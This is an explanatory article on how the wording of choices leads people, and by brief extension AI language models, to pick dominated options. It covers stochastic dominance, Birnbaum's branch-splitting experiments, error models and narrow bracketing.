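# Framing and dominated choices in people and AI agents

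## What is a dominated option, and how can a description lead someone to choose it?

An option is dominated if another available option is at least as good in every respect that matters to the chooser and better in at least one. Choosing it means giving something up for nothing. People rarely do this when they can see how the options compare, but psychologists and economists have designed choices in which most people take the dominated option because the wording hides the comparison. Researchers have since given AI models choices of this kind.

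Suppose two online shops sell the same kettle, with the same delivery date and right of return. One charges $40 in total and the other $42. Anyone who prefers to pay less picks the first shop without thinking. Now suppose the first shop lists the kettle at "$40, delivery included" and the second at "$45, now 20% off, plus $6 delivery". The second shop's total is still $42, because the discount lowers the price to $36 and delivery adds $6. But the buyer has to do the sum to find that out, and a buyer who stops at $36 picks the second shop and pays $2 more for the same kettle.

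The two price lists are *frames*, or descriptions of the same options and outcomes. A presentation is *transparent* when the chooser can see at a glance that one option dominates the other, and *opaque* when the chooser has to work it out.

### Dominance when the outcome is uncertain

The price of a kettle is certain, but most research on dominance uses lotteries (also called gambles), which are options described by their possible outcomes and the probability of each. One lottery can dominate another in two ways, one stricter than the other.

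One lottery statewise dominates another if it gives at least as good an outcome in every possible state of the world, and a better outcome in at least one. A state of the world is one way things might turn out, such as a coin landing heads. If you add a dollar to one prize in a raffle and change nothing else, the new raffle statewise dominates the old one.

First-order stochastic dominance depends only on the amounts and their chances, not on which state produces which prize. Lottery A dominates lottery B in this sense if, for every amount x, A gives at least as high a chance as B of x or more, and for some x a higher chance. In symbols, P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for all x, with strict inequality for some x.

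Two lotteries depend on a single toss of a fair coin. Lottery A pays $10 on heads and $30 on tails. Lottery B pays $20 on heads and $10 on tails.

| Amount x | Chance that A pays x or more | Chance that B pays x or more |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100% | 100% |
| $20 | 50% | 50% |
| $30 | 50% | 0% |

The table needs only three rows because the chances can change only at amounts that one of the lotteries pays. A's chance is at least as high as B's in every row and higher at $30, so A stochastically dominates B. A does not dominate B statewise, however, because B pays $10 more on heads. Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, but not the reverse. A higher average does not establish dominance either. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average, but it does not dominate a sure $40, because it gives only a 50% chance of $40 or more.

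The case for obeying the weaker relation comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. On that account, the chooser gives each outcome x a value u(x), multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. For the coin lotteries, A scores ½u(10) + ½u(30) and B scores ½u(20) + ½u(10). The difference is ½[u(30) − u(20)], which is positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, however much they dislike risk.

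In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) point to regret as one respectable reason to resist, and give the following pair.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 gives a 62% chance of at least €9, compared with 58% for Lottery 2, and both give a 20% chance of €30, so Lottery 1 stochastically dominates Lottery 2. But in the last column, someone who chose Lottery 1 gets nothing and knows that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who dreads that regret might knowingly choose Lottery 2. In an earlier experiment with the same lotteries but prizes a third as large, in pounds, 42% of 90 people chose Lottery 2, though their choices alone do not show whether regret was the reason.

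Calling it a mistake to choose a stochastically dominated lottery assumes that the chooser cares only about how much she may get and how likely each amount is. This assumption isn't needed when the lottery is statewise dominated, because whatever happens, it never pays more than the one she turned down, so choosing it cannot spare her any regret.

### Why dominance and invariance are the hardest principles to give up

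Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, identified four principles that expected utility theory assumes, apart from some technical conditions. They ranked these principles by how hard it would be for a theory of rational choice to do without each.

The most disputable is *cancellation*, which says that a state that yields the same outcome whichever option one picks should not affect the choice. If someone prefers A to B, she should also prefer "A if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing" to "B if it rains tomorrow, otherwise nothing". The argument for it is that only one state will occur, so it makes sense to compare the options state by state and ignore the states where the outcomes are the same. The economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg found counterexamples that many theorists thought reasonable. In a version that Tversky and Kahneman ran,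 78% of respondents preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When the experimenters cut both chances of winning to a quarter, 58% preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the option one picked in the first and a 75% chance of getting nothing, so switching violates cancellation. Several theorists concluded that cancellation should be dropped.

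*Transitivity* requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence of it is the money pump, in which a person with circular preferences pays a little for each exchange and ends up with the option she started with and less money. But transitivity assumes that an option's value doesn't depend on the alternatives. Regret makes it depend on them, and some theories based on regret do not require transitivity.

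*Dominance*, in its plain form, requires choosing an option over another if it is better in one state and at least as good in all others. Tversky and Kahneman thought this principle simpler and more compelling than cancellation or transitivity. Theorists who gave up one of those two generally kept dominance.

*Invariance* requires that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent if the chooser would agree, on reflection, that they present the same problem. She should then make the same choice under both, even if she has not reflected. Theories of choice seldom state invariance as an axiom because they already assume it when they treat a lottery as a set of amounts with probabilities, so that two ways of writing out the same set describe the same lottery.

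Dominated choices, and choices that change with the wording of the options, were a more serious problem for the theory of rational choice than the Allais problem. Theorists could answer Allais by weakening the theory until it permitted what people do. But a theory weakened enough to permit these other choices would no longer be a standard of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that no single theory could be both a standard for choice and an accurate description of it.

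Most people accept dominance as a general rule when experimenters ask them about it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted to have each of a set of rules applied to their choices between lotteries or to choose for themselves, with real money at stake. Stochastic dominance was the most popular of six standard rules. 90% accepted it, while only 9% accepted its opposite. Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. Dominance was still the most widely accepted of the four rules they tested, at 83%, compared with 68% for transitivity.

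Accepting the rule did little to help people follow it. Among those who accepted dominance in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 85% broke it at least once in four questions, which the experimenters had picked because earlier studies found violations there. The experimenters then showed each person the rule alongside the choice that broke it. In 29% of these conflicts the person changed the choice to fit the rule, in 21% they gave up the rule, and in 49% they changed neither. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) re-examined the experiment in *Reconsidering mistakes* and found no evidence that people see their violations of dominance as mistakes. They suggest that people may fail to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. Herweg and colleagues suggest instead that some people break the rule on purpose. Deliberate and mistaken violations were about equally common in their data, but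 they had chosen lotteries that give people prone to regret a motive to break the rule, which should have raised the deliberate share.

### Framing effects with and without a wrong answer

Many framing effects involve no dominated option. The best-known medical case comes from McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, who asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some saw how many patients survive:

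| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

Others saw the same figures as deaths: 10, 32 and 66 for surgery, and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 respondents given the survival frame favoured radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 given the mortality frame. A *framing gap* is the difference in how often people choose an option under two equivalent descriptions, and here it was 26 percentage points. The gap was no smaller for physicians than for patients. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero feels like a bigger gain than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%.

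The test for stochastic dominance works on years of life as well as on dollars. Radiation gives a better chance of surviving the treatment and of living at least a year, but surgery gives a better chance of living at least five years, so neither dominates. A patient who cares most about the coming year can defend radiation, and one who hopes for a long life can defend surgery. Each respondent saw only one frame, so no single answer is a mistake. The fault appears only when the two groups are compared. If they were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in every 100 would have answered differently had they read the other version.

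Such cases are also debatable, because a description can remind the chooser of something she cares about, such as the fear of dying on the operating table. It is then less clear that she would consider the two versions the same problem.

A *framing-induced dominance violation* is much harder to defend. The chooser takes the dominated option under one description and rejects it under an equivalent one, as with the kettle. Someone who prefers more to less cannot defend paying $42 as a matter of taste, because by her own tastes $40 is better. Regret does not explain the switch either, if both descriptions attach the same outcomes to the same states. A person who took the dominated lottery to avoid regret would have the same reason to take it under both descriptions.

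In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people choose between lotteries in one of two ways. If they notice that one lottery dominates the other, they take it without weighing anything. Otherwise, they put a value on each lottery as described and take the higher. When the description hides the dominance, they have to use the second method, and whatever the description makes prominent can affect their valuations. For instance, it may set the point from which they count gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman told one group to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. They told another group to imagine being $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; only 36% took the sure loss. Both groups faced a choice between a sure $400 and an even chance of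 $300 or $500. Neither option dominates the other in this example, but the same shift in valuation can lead people to choose a dominated option when they haven't noticed the dominance.

A description could not lead someone to choose a dominated option if they rewrote every problem in one standard form. For the kettle, that form is the total price. For lotteries, it could be a table showing the chance of getting each amount or more. Tversky and Kahneman note that people make a similar adjustment automatically in vision, so a white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks white and round, not grey and oval. People do not do this spontaneously with choices. Ranking lotteries by their average payout would also prevent the mistake, since a dominating lottery always has the higher average, but most people do not value money and chances that way.

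People choose a dominated option much less often when its description is transparent, but some still choose it. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, recruited people online and found that 68% chose the dominated gamble when its description was opaque, against 18% when it was transparent. These shares are called *violation rates*. Some people take the worse option through haste or inattention, however plainly it is described. Williams, in *Violations of first order stochastic dominance*, reports rates from under 10% to around 50% across studies, depending on the task and how complex the lotteries are. Framing is also only one possible cause. Kourouxous and Bauer (2019) review the field in *Violations of Dominance in Decision-Making* and also list reference points, a preference for certainty,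 limits on reasoning, and emotion. A violation rate from a single description therefore cannot show that the description caused the violations. An experimenter also needs the rate under an equivalent description.

### Terms for AI models

The AI systems in this research are mostly large language models, programs that continue a text. The *prompt* is the text a model starts from, including any instructions and the description of the options, so changing the frame means changing the prompt. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This drawing is called *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how varied it is. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most likely piece, and raising the temperature makes less likely pieces come up more often. Given the same prompt,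 a model can therefore pick the better lottery on one run and the dominated one on the next, so experimenters usually repeat each question many times to measure the violation rate, the share of runs in which the model picks the dominated option.

Many models also have a *reasoning setting*, which controls how much reasoning they write out before the final answer. This setting matters for opaque choices, which require arithmetic. An *agent* is a model that acts on someone's behalf through tools or an interface, for example by searching shops and placing an order. Much of an agent's prompt comes from the pages it opens, so a seller may have written the description of the options.

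## How does rewriting a gamble's branches make most people choose the worse one?

Tversky and Kahneman used two versions of a problem about coloured marbles to show how rewording can hide dominance. The player picks a box, draws a marble from it at random, and wins or loses an amount that depends on the colour. They gave 88 people this version:

| | 90% white | 6% red | 1% green | 1% blue | 2% yellow |
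|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $0 | win $45 | win $30 | lose $15 | lose $15 |
| Option B | $0 | win $45 | win $45 | lose $10 | lose $15 |

Every colour is at least as good in B as in A, and green and blue are better. All 88 people chose B.

Another 124 people saw a shorter version. Tversky and Kahneman had merged the colours that led to the same result, which were blue and yellow in A and red and green in B:

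| | White | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option C | 90%: $0 | 6%: win $45 | 1%: win $30 | 3%: lose $15 |
| Option D | 90%: $0 | 7%: win $45 | 1%: lose $10 | 2%: lose $15 |

C has the same outcomes as A with the same chances, and D has the same as B, so D is still the better lottery, worth 20 cents more on average. But 58% of participants chose C, even though the experimenters had told everyone that one in ten participants, picked at random, would play for real. Most people also put a higher cash value on C than on D.

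Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that C now looks better when a green marble is drawn, because green wins $30 in C and loses $10 in D. C also has two winning colours and one losing colour, and D has the reverse.

In *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory in gambles*, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum (2004) pointed out two weaknesses in this test. With 124 people, 58% is not reliably more than half, so the short version may just have confused people into guessing. The two versions also differ in several ways at once, including which colours seem to match and how many of them win or lose, so we can't tell from the result which differences mattered.

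### Birnbaum's recipe

A *branch* is one probability-outcome pair in the description of a lottery, such as "5% chance of $12". Merging all branches that have the same outcome gives the *coalesced form* of the lottery. Dividing a branch into several with the same outcome gives a *split form*. Neither step changes what the lottery pays or how often.

In 1997 Birnbaum published a recipe that uses splitting to make a dominated lottery attractive. He predicted in print, before anyone had tested it, that most people would choose the worse lottery. The recipe has three steps:

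1. Start with a root gamble, here a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12.
2. Split the low branch into two 5% chances of $12, and raise one of them to $14. The result, G+, is slightly better than the root.
3. Return to the root, split its high branch into an 85% and a 5% chance of $96, and lower the 5% part to $90. The result, G−, is slightly worse than the root.

People then choose between these two lotteries:

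| G+ | G− |
|---|---|
| 90% chance of $96 | 85% chance of $96 |
| 5% chance of $14 | 5% chance of $90 |
| 5% chance of $12 | 10% chance of $12 |

Someone who reads across the rows sees similar chances of $96, similar chances of $12, and $90 against $14 in between. G− looks better. The chance of getting each amount or more shows that it is worse:

| Amount x | Chance that G+ pays x or more | Chance that G− pays x or more |
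|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

G+ is also worth 40 cents more on average. A second round of splitting makes its advantage easy to see, because it gives both lotteries branches of the same size:

| Chance | G+ in split form | G− in split form |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | $12 | $12 |

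Other numbers work too, so a tester can write new pairs for people or AI models, but the two changes to the prizes have to be small. Birnbaum (2000), in *Decision Making in the Lab and on the Web*, gives a pair with a lowest prize of $2 and middle prizes of $40 in G+ and $50 in G−, for which his theory predicts that people will usually choose the better gamble. Pairs that produce the error also rarely arise by chance. In Birnbaum's simulation of random pairs of three-branch gambles, the theory predicted a dominated choice in fewer than 2 pairs out of 10,000.

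The recipe also helps to locate the fault in people's reasoning. The argument that G+ is better than G− runs through the root:

- G+ is better than a 90% chance of $96 and two 5% chances of $12, because $14 is more than $12.
- That lottery is the root with its low branch split.
- The root is the same as an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12.
- That lottery is better than G−, because $96 is more than $90.

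The comparisons of prizes require only that people prefer more money to less. The two rewritings require that splitting a branch does not change their preferences, and combining the steps requires transitivity. Anyone who consistently prefers G− must violate at least one of these assumptions.

Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, ran the first test with 100 students. They mixed four pairs made with the recipe into more than 100 other choices. In these four pairs, 73%, 61%, 73% and 73% of the students chose the dominated gamble. The same students chose a dominated option only 4% of the time in 12 choices where the dominance was obvious. They were also asked how much they would pay to get their preferred gamble instead of the other. The average offer was $7.98 in favour of the worse gamble, counting offers for the better one as negative.

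The 4% rate suggests that these students did prefer more money to less. If transitivity failed, someone would prefer G+ to the root and the root to G−, but G− to G+. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, looked for people who see the dominance in the simpler comparisons but miss it in the full pair. According to Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, they found little evidence that more than a few people do so. The remaining explanation is splitting. In Birnbaum's theory, choosers give the parts of a split branch more total weight than they gave the whole branch, so splitting the low branch makes G+ seem worse and splitting the high branch makes G− seem better.

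### Display and splitting

Reviewers of the first experiments wondered whether the students had stopped thinking because they were tired and had no money at stake. Birnbaum and Teresa Martin cut the task to 14 choices on a single page, and offered real prizes of up to $220 in two of their studies. Most people still chose the dominated gambles.

Another possibility was that people find decimal probabilities hard to read. Birnbaum tested this in the 2004 paper with 3,440 people, mostly recruited online. He showed different groups the same choices in different displays, and every group saw them in both coalesced and split form. Three people in each study played one of their choices for up to $110. The table gives the share who chose G− over G+ in some of the groups.

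| How the display gave the chances | Coalesced form | Split form |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal probabilities | 63% | 13% |
| Slices of a pie chart | 66% | 12% |
| Number of tickets for each prize | 71% | 6% |
| A list of all 20 tickets | 61% | 9% |
| Chance of winning each amount or more | 80% | 18% |

Across all 12 groups and two pairs of gambles, people chose the dominated gamble 64.3% of the time in coalesced form and 12.2% of the time in split form. This gap of 52 percentage points is far larger than the differences between most of the displays.

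In the list of tickets, G+ had eighteen for $96, one for $14 and one for $12, while G− had seventeen for $96, one for $90 and two for $12. Crossing out the tickets that the two gambles shared would have made the choice easy, leaving $96 and $14 in G+ against $90 and $12 in G−. But the list put all the tickets for one prize on the same line, and people seem to have treated each line as a branch. When Birnbaum allowed no more than ten tickets on a line, which split the $96 tickets of both gambles over two lines, the violation rate averaged 53% over the two pairs, the lowest for any of the new displays in coalesced form.

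The result was more surprising when the display gave the chance of winning each amount or more. These figures define stochastic dominance, yet the violation rate averaged 83%, compared with 62% in a control group that saw ordinary probabilities. Apparently, the right figures are not enough if people do not know how to compare them.

Birnbaum also separated the two changes that Tversky and Kahneman had made together. He gave 157 students pairs of gambles with marbles, using either the same colours in both gambles or all different colours. In coalesced form, 74.6% chose the dominated gamble when the colours matched and 74.1% when they did not. In split form, the rates were 14.6% and 16.6%. Matching colours made almost no difference, so merging the branches probably caused most of the effect in the original problem too. The evidence is indirect, though, because Birnbaum's gambles had only gains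 and the original also had losses.

### Can people learn to see the dominance?

Violations are less common among people with more education. *Testing Critical Properties of Decision Making on the Internet* (Birnbaum, 1999) compared 124 students in a laboratory with 1,224 people online, many of them recruited through two academic societies whose members study decisions. Drawing on this study and a later one by Birnbaum, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues put the violation rate at about 70% for people who had finished high school, 60% for those with a bachelor's degree and 50% for those with a PhD. It was 42% for people with a PhD who had also read an article or book on decision making. The groups may also differ in ability or care, so the figures do not show that teaching helps. Birnbaum suspected that teaching would help, but only at the level of a graduate course.

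Some of his later co-authors were more hopeful. Their disagreement began in 2010 and led to the two experiments by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues. Both experiments trained people with an animation that let them switch a pair of gambles between coalesced and split form. Participants were told to compare the gambles ticket by ticket, and they had to switch at least six times before going on. Both sides agreed that a violation rate significantly below 50% after training would be impressive.

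For the first experiment they recruited 1,309 people online and assigned them at random to three groups. One group chose between G+ and G−, with the prizes now in pounds, trained on that pair and chose again. Another group started and trained with a similar pair, F+ and F−, before choosing between G+ and G−. The F gambles had 25 tickets:

| F+ | F− |
|---|---|
| 23 tickets for £98 | 22 tickets for £98 |
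| 1 ticket for £8 | 1 ticket for £92 |
| 1 ticket for £4 | 2 tickets for £4 |

The last group had no training and saw G+ and G− only in split form. The experimenters excluded duplicate internet addresses and the fastest and slowest 5% of responses, which left 1,072 people.

Before training, 68% chose G− and 71% chose F−, compared with 18% in the split-form group. Training lowered the rate of choosing the worse gamble by 11 points overall, from 68% to 55% among people who trained on the pair they were tested on and from 71% to 63% among those who trained on the other pair. The 11-point drop is a net figure, since 24% of the trained people switched to the better gamble and 13% switched away from it.

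When people chose during the training, with both forms in view, only 33% chose the dominated gamble. Of the 302 people who had first chosen the dominated gamble and then chose correctly during training, 177 went back to a dominated gamble afterwards. Most of these people could evidently use the split form when they saw it, but did not construct it for themselves afterwards.

The second experiment, with 1,998 people, tested several possible reasons why the training had so little effect. The table gives the share who chose G−.

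| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No training, only a 20-second wait | 65% | 66% |
| Training | 70% | 59% |
| Training, and a question about which gamble is more likely to give a better outcome | 77% | 61% |
| As above, with "I am indifferent" as a possible answer | 74% | 53% |
| Training before any choice | – | 56% |

The group that only waited did not improve, so practice does not explain the effect of training. Only 17 of the 401 people who could say they were indifferent did so before training, so people did not choose the worse gamble merely because they had to pick one. People who trained before making any choice had no earlier answer to stick to, but their violation rate was not significantly lower than the ordinary training group's.

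To test whether people knowingly chose the worse gamble, the experimenters asked which one was "more likely to yield a better outcome". In the group that had to pick one gamble for each question, 305 people preferred G− before training, and 294 of them also chose it in answer to this question. This counts against the idea that people see the dominance and ignore it. However, some people may have thought the question asked which gamble was better overall. When the same group saw a pair in which one gamble was more likely to pay more but the other had a higher average, almost half their answers to the question were wrong.

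The effect of splitting was clearest when the experimenters asked the 401 people to choose between G+ and its own split form. The two differ only in how the tickets for the top prize are grouped, so neither is better. Before training, 132 people said they were indifferent, 55 preferred the coalesced form and 214 preferred the split form. Writing the £96 prize on two branches therefore made the same gamble more attractive to more than half of them. After training, only about a quarter of those who had stated a preference changed to indifference.

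People who switched more often between the two forms during training were somewhat less likely to choose the dominated gamble afterwards. More practice might help, but careful people may simply have both switched more and learned more.

### Separating mistakes from random errors

A violation rate includes slips, such as pressing the wrong button or misreading a number. But people who were only guessing would choose the dominated gamble about half the time. If 100 people flipped a coin for each of four pairs, about 6 would pick the dominated gamble every time, whereas 41 out of 100 did so in Birnbaum and Navarrete's experiment.

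Experimenters can estimate how many violations are mistakes by showing the same pair twice in one session, with other choices in between. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, explains how to analyse the answers with a *true-and-error model*. The model assumes that each person's preference stays the same during the session, but that they sometimes give the opposite answer by mistake. So if someone answers differently the second time, one of the two answers must be a mistake.

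Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used this method in their second experiment. After the wait, the 402 untrained people chose between G+ and G− twice:

| | Chose G− the second time | Chose G+ the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose G− the first time | 219 | 47 |
| Chose G+ the first time | 48 | 88 |

Let e be the chance of a mistake on any one answer. A person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Of 402 people, 95, or 23.6%, gave different answers, so e is about 13.7%.

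Let p be the share of people who really prefer G−. The people who choose G− are those who prefer it and make no mistake, and those who prefer G+ but make one. The expected violation rate is therefore p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. The observed rate was 66.3%, which gives a p of about 72%.

The corrected figure is higher than the observed one because random mistakes pull any rate towards 50%, so the correction also lowers rates that are below 50%. In a made-up example of Birnbaum's, if 25% of answers violate dominance and 20% of people change their answer, the model estimates that 18% of people really prefer the dominated option.

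The training reduced the share of people who truly preferred the dominated gambles, and did not just change how often people made mistakes. The model estimated that 63% of the trained group preferred G− and 59% preferred F−, compared with 72% and 74% of the untrained group.

These estimates assume that people who prefer the better gamble make mistakes as often as people who prefer the worse one. Without that assumption, two answers per person are not enough to determine the share who really prefer the dominated option, which in Birnbaum's example could be anywhere from about 15% to 35%. The model also predicts that equal numbers of people will switch in each direction, which fits the 47 and 48 in the table well.

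In the model, Birnbaum uses "true" preference to mean whatever systematically drives the answers in a particular experiment, such as a faulty rule for comparing gambles. Such a preference need not be deep or lasting. Someone with a "true" preference for G− might give it up as soon as another person explained the mistake.

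## How do separate decisions add up to a dominated result?

When people make several decisions one at a time and the outcomes add up, the combined result can be dominated even if none of the options they picked was. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions and told them to look at both before answering. The percentages show the share of people who chose each option.

| | Safe option | Risky option |
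|---|---|---|
| First decision | A: a sure gain of $240 (84%) | B: a 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing (16%) |
| Second decision | C: a sure loss of $750 (13%) | D: a 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing (87%) |

Neither decision contains a dominated option. But 73% of people chose A and D, and only 3% chose B and C. Adding up the outcomes gives:

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
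| A and D | win $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | win $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together are $10 better in both columns. People were very surprised to learn this, because each of their two answers had seemed reasonable. Many people avoid risk when choosing between gains and accept it when choosing between losses, a pattern that Kahneman and Tversky built into prospect theory, their account of how people value gambles. B is D with $1,000 added to both outcomes, so the two carry the same risk. People who chose A and D gave up $10 on average to avoid that risk in the first decision, then took it on in the second, where avoiding it would have cost nothing on average.

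The dominance here is stochastic, not statewise. The two gambles are independent, so there is a 3 in 16 chance that B wins nothing and D loses nothing. In that case, someone who chose A and D finishes $990 ahead of someone who chose B and C. There is an equal chance that B wins and D loses, which leaves the person who chose A and D $1,010 behind.

Economists call it *narrow bracketing* when someone makes each of several decisions without considering their combined outcome. A broad bracketer compares the combinations of choices instead. This problem has four combinations, and listing them is another way to frame it.

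### Why most attitudes to risk lead to this mistake

Rabin and Weizsäcker proved in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* that separate decisions can add up to a dominated result under much weaker conditions than the example seems to need. The example seems to need someone who dislikes risk among gains and likes it among losses. Their proof uses two measures of how a person values a lottery. Her *certainty equivalent* is the sure amount she likes exactly as much as the lottery. Her *risk premium* is the lottery's average payout minus her certainty equivalent, which is the amount she would give up on average to avoid the risk. To *shift* a lottery is to add the same amount to all its outcomes.

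Their first proposition concerns a narrow bracketer whose risk premium for some lottery changes by more than d dollars when the lottery is shifted. There is then a pair of independent decisions, each with two options, in which she chooses a combination d dollars worse than another she could have had.

To prove it, call the version with the higher risk premium H and the other version L. H pays s more than L, where s may be negative. Let e be a very small sum of money.

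1. Offer her H or a sure amount that is e more than her certainty equivalent for H. She takes the sure amount.
2. Offer her L or a sure amount that is e less than her certainty equivalent for L. She takes the lottery.
3. She now has L plus CE(H) + e, where CE stands for her certainty equivalent. The opposite choices would have given her H plus CE(L) − e, which has the same chances as L plus s + CE(L) − e.
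4. Both totals contain the same risk, so they differ by a fixed amount. The opposite choices are better by s + CE(L) − CE(H) − 2e.
5. If L pays m on average, H pays m + s. Then CE(L) is m minus her premium for L, and CE(H) is m + s minus her premium for H. Putting these into step 4 leaves the premium for H minus the premium for L, minus 2e. When e is small enough, this is more than d.

For example, suppose someone follows expected utility theory and values each amount x at √x, so she dislikes risk at every level. An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $25 to her, which is $25 below its average. This gap is her risk premium. Adding $576 to both outcomes gives an even chance of $576 or $676, which is worth $625 to her, so her premium falls to $1.

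She would therefore take a sure $26 over the first lottery, and she would take the second lottery over a sure $624. Together these choices give her an even chance of $602 or $702. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of $624 or $724, which is $22 better.

The proof assumes only that a person can compare any two lotteries, prefers more money to less, and has a certainty equivalent for every lottery on offer. It does not assume expected utility theory. The same construction works if her risk premium changes with the wording of the lottery rather than with the amounts.

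### The exception and its limits

A narrow bracketer is safe from this construction only if her risk premium stays the same when a fixed amount is added to every outcome of a lottery. Within expected utility theory, this requires *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. A risk-averse person with CARA values an amount x at −e^(−rx), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718… and r measures how much she dislikes risk. Adding s to every outcome multiplies all her values by e^(−rs), which leaves her ranking of lotteries unchanged and raises each certainty equivalent by s. Someone who cares only about the average payout is the limiting case in which r is zero.

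For independent lotteries, the certainty equivalents of a person with CARA also add up. The best choice in each decision is then part of the best combination, so she never ends up with a dominated one. She makes the same choices whether she brackets narrowly or broadly, and *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* proves that nobody could tell from such choices which she was doing.

Few people are likely to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Someone who did would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble whether they had a thousand dollars in the bank or a million. Most evidence suggests that people mind a given risk less when they start with more money. Rabin and Weizsäcker caution, however, that most estimates of risk attitudes already assume that people ignore their income from outside the experiment.

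The exception also depends on the lotteries being independent. Suppose a person chooses between a sure $45 and a bet that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and also between a sure $45 and a bet that pays $100 if the same coin lands tails. A narrow bracketer who dislikes risk enough takes the sure amount twice and gets $90, although the two bets together would have paid $100 for certain. Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, proved for a broad class of preferences that when sources of income can be correlated, a person always respects dominance only if a single valuation of her total income can explain her choices. Ranking lotteries by their average payout meets this condition, but other forms of CARA with narrow bracketing do not.

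Taking some account of the total is not enough either. Rabin and Weizsäcker's third proposition concerns people who maximise a mixture of two scores:

U = k × (expected value of u for the total) + (1 − k) × (sum of the expected values of u for each decision alone)

Here u is the value a decision maker puts on an amount of money, and k is the weight they give to the total, with k = 1 meaning that they bracket broadly. If k is less than 1, even 0.99, and u is a smooth function outside the CARA family, they will choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions, each between a sure amount and an even-chance gamble. The proposition does not establish how much they lose or how often they would meet such a pair in life.

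People may also consider some decisions together and others separately. In Ke and Zhang's model, someone who considers all her investments together and all her insurance together avoids dominated combinations within each group, but her investments and insurance combined can still be dominated. Merging groups makes it easier to avoid dominated combinations.

### How often people choose the dominated combination

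Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the original problem with 190 people, mostly students, in a London laboratory. In the small version, the sure gain was £2.40, the sure loss was £7.50 and the gambles were for £10. In the large version, these amounts were 100 times as large. The researchers told participants a day ahead that they would receive £22 for coming, so that they might already think of this money as theirs and feel any loss from it as real.

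| How the problem appeared | People | Chose A and D |
|---|---|---|
| Two decisions, small real stakes | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions, small hypothetical stakes | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions, large hypothetical stakes | 48 | 54% |
| One choice between the four combinations, small real stakes | 45 | 0% |

At small stakes, paying people made no significant difference to how often they chose A and D. A larger share chose them when the stakes were large and hypothetical, though the groups were small. When people saw the four combinations with the outcomes added up, nobody chose A and D. A dislike of complicated lotteries does not explain the original choices, because A and D together are about as complex as the pair that dominates them, as *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) points out.

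A survey of a representative sample of Americans gave similar results with large hypothetical stakes. It included the original problem and three new ones. The table shows how often people chose the dominated combination, which in every row is the sure amount (or "nothing") in the first decision and the gamble in the second.

| First decision | Second decision | Two decisions | Four combinations |
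|---|---|---|---|
| Win $240, or a 25% chance to win $1,000 | Lose $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 | 66% | 6% |
| Nothing, or an even chance to lose $500 or win $600 | Lose $500, or an even chance to lose $1,000 or nothing | 50% | 29% |
| Win $1,500, or an even chance to win $1,000 or $2,100 | Lose $500, or an even chance to lose $1,000 or nothing | 50% | not tested |
| Win $850, or an even chance to win $100 or $1,600 | Lose $650, or an even chance to lose $1,550 or win $100 | 40% | 3% |

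The framing gap for the original problem was 60 percentage points. In the third problem, no combination of choices can leave the chooser with less than she started with, so a broad bracketer would not face a loss. Yet 67% took the gamble in the second decision, as people tend to do when trying to avoid a loss.

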